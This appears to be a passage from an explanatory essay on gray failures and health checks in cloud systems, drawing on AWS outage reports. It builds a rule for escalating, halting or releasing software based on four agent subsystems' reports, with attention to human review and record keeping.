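Redundancy can even make matters worse. Suppose a data centre has n central switches, and answering one user means sending m requests to other servers, each through a randomly chosen switch. The probability that a particular switch handles at least one of them is

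1 − ((n − 1) / n)^m.

If a user's 20 requests are spread randomly across 4 switches, the chance that at least one request passes through a particular switch is 99.7%, so one switch that silently loses data will affect nearly every user. If each switch has a 1% chance of such a fault, the chance that at least one is faulty is 4% with 4 switches and 15% with 16. Extra switches help when a switch stops completely, because the network then routes around it.

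Automatic repairs can also spread a gray failure. In one Azure incident, a storage server was running out of space, but a bug kept the storage manager from detecting this, so the manager kept sending it data. The server repeatedly crashed, restarted and received more data until a failure detector classified it as beyond repair and took it out of service. The remaining servers then had to take on more data with less space, and more of them failed the same way.

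Huang and colleagues say, from experience rather than a published count, that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents. They recommend replacing the single heartbeat with several measures of health, much as a doctor checks temperature and blood pressure as well as pulse. They also suggest combining observations from many parts of the system and sending test requests that imitate what users do. They concede that a cloud company can't track how every application uses its service, and that too many test requests can burden an already struggling system.

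### Health checks that remove working servers

A more thorough health check can lead a system to shut down working servers. *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*, Haken's guide for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, distinguishes shallow checks, which test only the server itself, from deep checks, which also test things the server depends on, such as a database. A deep check lets the system steer users away from a server that has lost its connection to the database. But if the database itself has a brief fault, every server fails the check at once. A program that automatically replaces unhealthy servers then begins to shut down all the working servers, and starting new ones may take longer than the fault would have lasted.

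When every destination for traffic looks unhealthy, AWS's approach is to fail open, which means ignoring the health checks and treating all the destinations as healthy. AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* describes this rule for Route 53, the service that directs users to internet addresses. AWS's *Update the target group health settings for your Network Load Balancer* describes a similar rule that applies when too few servers are healthy, and customers can set the threshold.

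A rough calculation supports this policy. Suppose each of ten servers has a 1% chance of failing its check independently, and there is a 0.1% chance that a shared fault makes all ten fail. If only one check fails, the fault is probably in that server. The chance of all ten failing independently at once is 1 in 10²⁰, so if all ten checks fail, the cause is almost certainly shared, and replacing the servers won't fix it.

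Amazon has doubts about failing open because it is sceptical of behaviour it can't fully reason about or test, according to an article by the Amazon engineer David Yanacek that Cui summarizes in *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus #6*. Where failing open isn't built in, Amazon prefers to give the load balancer, the program that shares out traffic, only the simpler checks. A separate system tests the dependencies, and past certain limits it must call a person instead of removing more servers. Cui also passes on a warning against health checks that include dependencies a server uses only occasionally. If one of those dependencies fails, it takes down the whole service, much as a floor on a minor quality rejects good agents.

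Failing open also suits only some decisions. Sending a user to a broken server wastes one request, and if every server is broken, the request would have failed anyway. But if all four subsystems report that a release is unsafe, a release system should halt, because going ahead could cause the full loss from an unsafe version. A system that suspends agents based on a trust score could reasonably adopt Amazon's limit and call a person before it suspends half of them in an hour.

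The AWS outage of October 2025 shows what can happen when there is no limit on removals. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a fault in the system that automatically manages internet addresses for one of its databases. Hours after AWS had repaired that fault, new servers were still going into service before they had received their network settings. Healthy parts of the load balancers then failed their health checks. The results alternated between failure and success, so the system kept removing capacity and putting it back. This extra work delayed the health checks, which led the system to remove more capacity.

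Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers switched off the automatic removals, which restored the healthy capacity and ended the connection errors. In the meantime, failed health checks had also shut down servers needed by another service, Lambda, while AWS was having trouble starting new ones. AWS has promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Failing open is weak protection here because it applies only when hardly any servers still look healthy, and removing part of the capacity can overload the rest.

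During the same outage, AWS's customer support site locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond, but the system returned invalid responses instead. Designers therefore have to plan for wrong reports as well as missing ones.

### A rule for the release example

A company can use these lessons to build a rule for its releases. As before, assume that releasing an unsafe version costs 4, halting a safe one costs 1, and investigating costs 0.2. The rule uses the average of the four reports as the pooled probability and their variance as the measure of spread. A company with good records should replace the average with a calibrated figure. The program applies these steps in order:

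1. If a report is missing, escalate.
2. If the pooled probability is below 0.2, halt.
3. If the security monitor reports less than 0.5, or the spread is above 0.08, escalate.
4. Otherwise, release the version if the pooled probability is above 0.8, and halt if it isn't.

Step 2 avoids pointless investigations. When the probability of safety is below 0.2, halting has an expected loss below 0.2, which is less than the loss from even a perfect investigation. The 0.8 threshold in step 4 follows from the losses. The other two limits are starting points that the company should adjust as it learns.

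| Tester, planner, data checker, security monitor | Average | Spread | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A: 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.101 | Escalate |
| Profile B: 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | Halt |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.047 | Escalate |
| 0.30, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.089 | Escalate |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | Release |

Profiles A and B have the same average but lead to different actions. If the company had used only the average, it would have released the versions in the third and fourth rows. The floor for the security monitor blocks one of them, and the limit on the spread blocks the other, in which the tester disagrees with the other agents.

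Escalation needs a response time to go with the time to alert. The person on duty should receive all four reports and the reason for the alarm, and should have a fixed time to answer, such as a day. If nobody answers, the current version stays in place. An urgent security fix needs a much shorter deadline and a named person who must decide.

The rule has the same weakness as the altimeters. If all four subsystems read one corrupted log and report 0.95, the spread is 0 and the company releases the version. The company needs independent evidence, as the A320 needed its radio altimeter. It could get this from the small trial that companies like Netflix already run before a full release. Counting failed requests as users experience them during that trial would also give some protection against gray failures.

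### Delays, false alarms and vetoes

The limit on the spread can easily be too strict. Four of the calibrated subsystems described earlier, which report either 0.8 or 0.2, would all agree on only 41% of versions. With a limit of 0.05, the company would escalate the other 59%. With a limit of 0.08, it would escalate only the 15% on which the subsystems split two against two. The designer of an altimeter test can choose a false alarm rate of 0.1% in advance because the errors have a known size, but a company has to find its own rate from past releases.

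Investigating even 15% of releases is a lot of work for a large company. At 1,000 releases a day and half an hour per investigation, it takes 75 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than nine people. The investigations also have to settle the question often enough. The minimum was 27% for an average of 0.75, but it rises to 50% for an average of 0.90, where releasing has an expected loss of only 0.4. If the company's investigations settle the question less often than that, it should raise the limit or drop the trigger.

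The floor for the security monitor also produces false alarms. Suppose the monitor reports less than 0.5 for 3% of safe versions, and the company has 1,000 safe versions a year. The floor would then trigger 30 needless investigations a year, at a total cost of 6. Each unsafe version it stops saves 3.8, which is the loss of 4 minus the 0.2 cost of investigating. The floor therefore saves more than it costs if it stops at least two unsafe versions a year that the company would otherwise have released.

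A harder problem is that the floor lets one subsystem delay almost everything. If the security monitor gets stuck at 0.10, the company has to escalate nearly every version that the other subsystems rate highly. An attacker who controls the monitor could use it to delay the fix that would shut the attacker out. Because the rule escalates instead of halting, a person can overrule the monitor, but after dismissing fifty false alarms they may not look carefully at the next one.

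The company can count how often the monitor forces an escalation and call the monitor's maintainers when the number jumps. The maintainers can then test the monitor on an old version known to be safe and on another with a known vulnerability. If it reports 0.10 for both, it is broken. Until the maintainers know whether the monitor is working, the company shouldn't go back to releasing versions automatically, because a wave of real attacks would produce the same jump. Using the median of three security monitors, as suggested earlier, also helps protect against a faulty monitor, including a captured one whose score of 1.0 would otherwise pass the floor.

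### Records for judging the rule afterwards

A reviewer needs to know what information the program had at the time. For each version, the company should keep the four original reports, the exact question each subsystem answered, the time, and each subsystem's software version and input data. The input data shows whether subsystems that agreed had used the same log. The company should also keep the average, the spread, the limits then in force and the action that followed. For an escalation, it should add who decided, how long it took, what the investigation found, and whether the person overruled the security monitor. Cloud services already offer some of this. AWS's *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target groups*, for instance, explains how customers can store detailed logs of each health check.

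The record also has to include what happened later. It should list incidents and user complaints for released versions, including those that no monitor detected, and the results of the random tests described earlier for halted versions.

Navigation engineers can check such records with the Stanford diagram, which Navipedia describes. It plots the actual error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis. Points below the diagonal are cases where the error exceeded its bound. The most serious are those where the error also exceeded the alert limit while the system still counted as available. The equivalent for a company is an unsafe version that the rule released automatically, and a reviewer should examine each one. Safe versions that the rule halted or escalated show the downside of the rule's caution.

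Rare failures are hard to measure by counting. If 300 automatic releases include no unsafe version, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe releases is below 1%, as long as the releases are similar and their faults unrelated. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million releases, again with no unsafe version. Aviation can set requirements that strict only because its engineers have a detailed model of the errors. A company that judges its rule by counting has to make a weaker claim.

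Complete records also let a reviewer test new thresholds before anyone relies on them. The reviewer can apply a floor of 0.6 instead of 0.5, or a spread limit of 0.10 instead of 0.08, to the old reports and see which release decisions would have changed and how those releases turned out.
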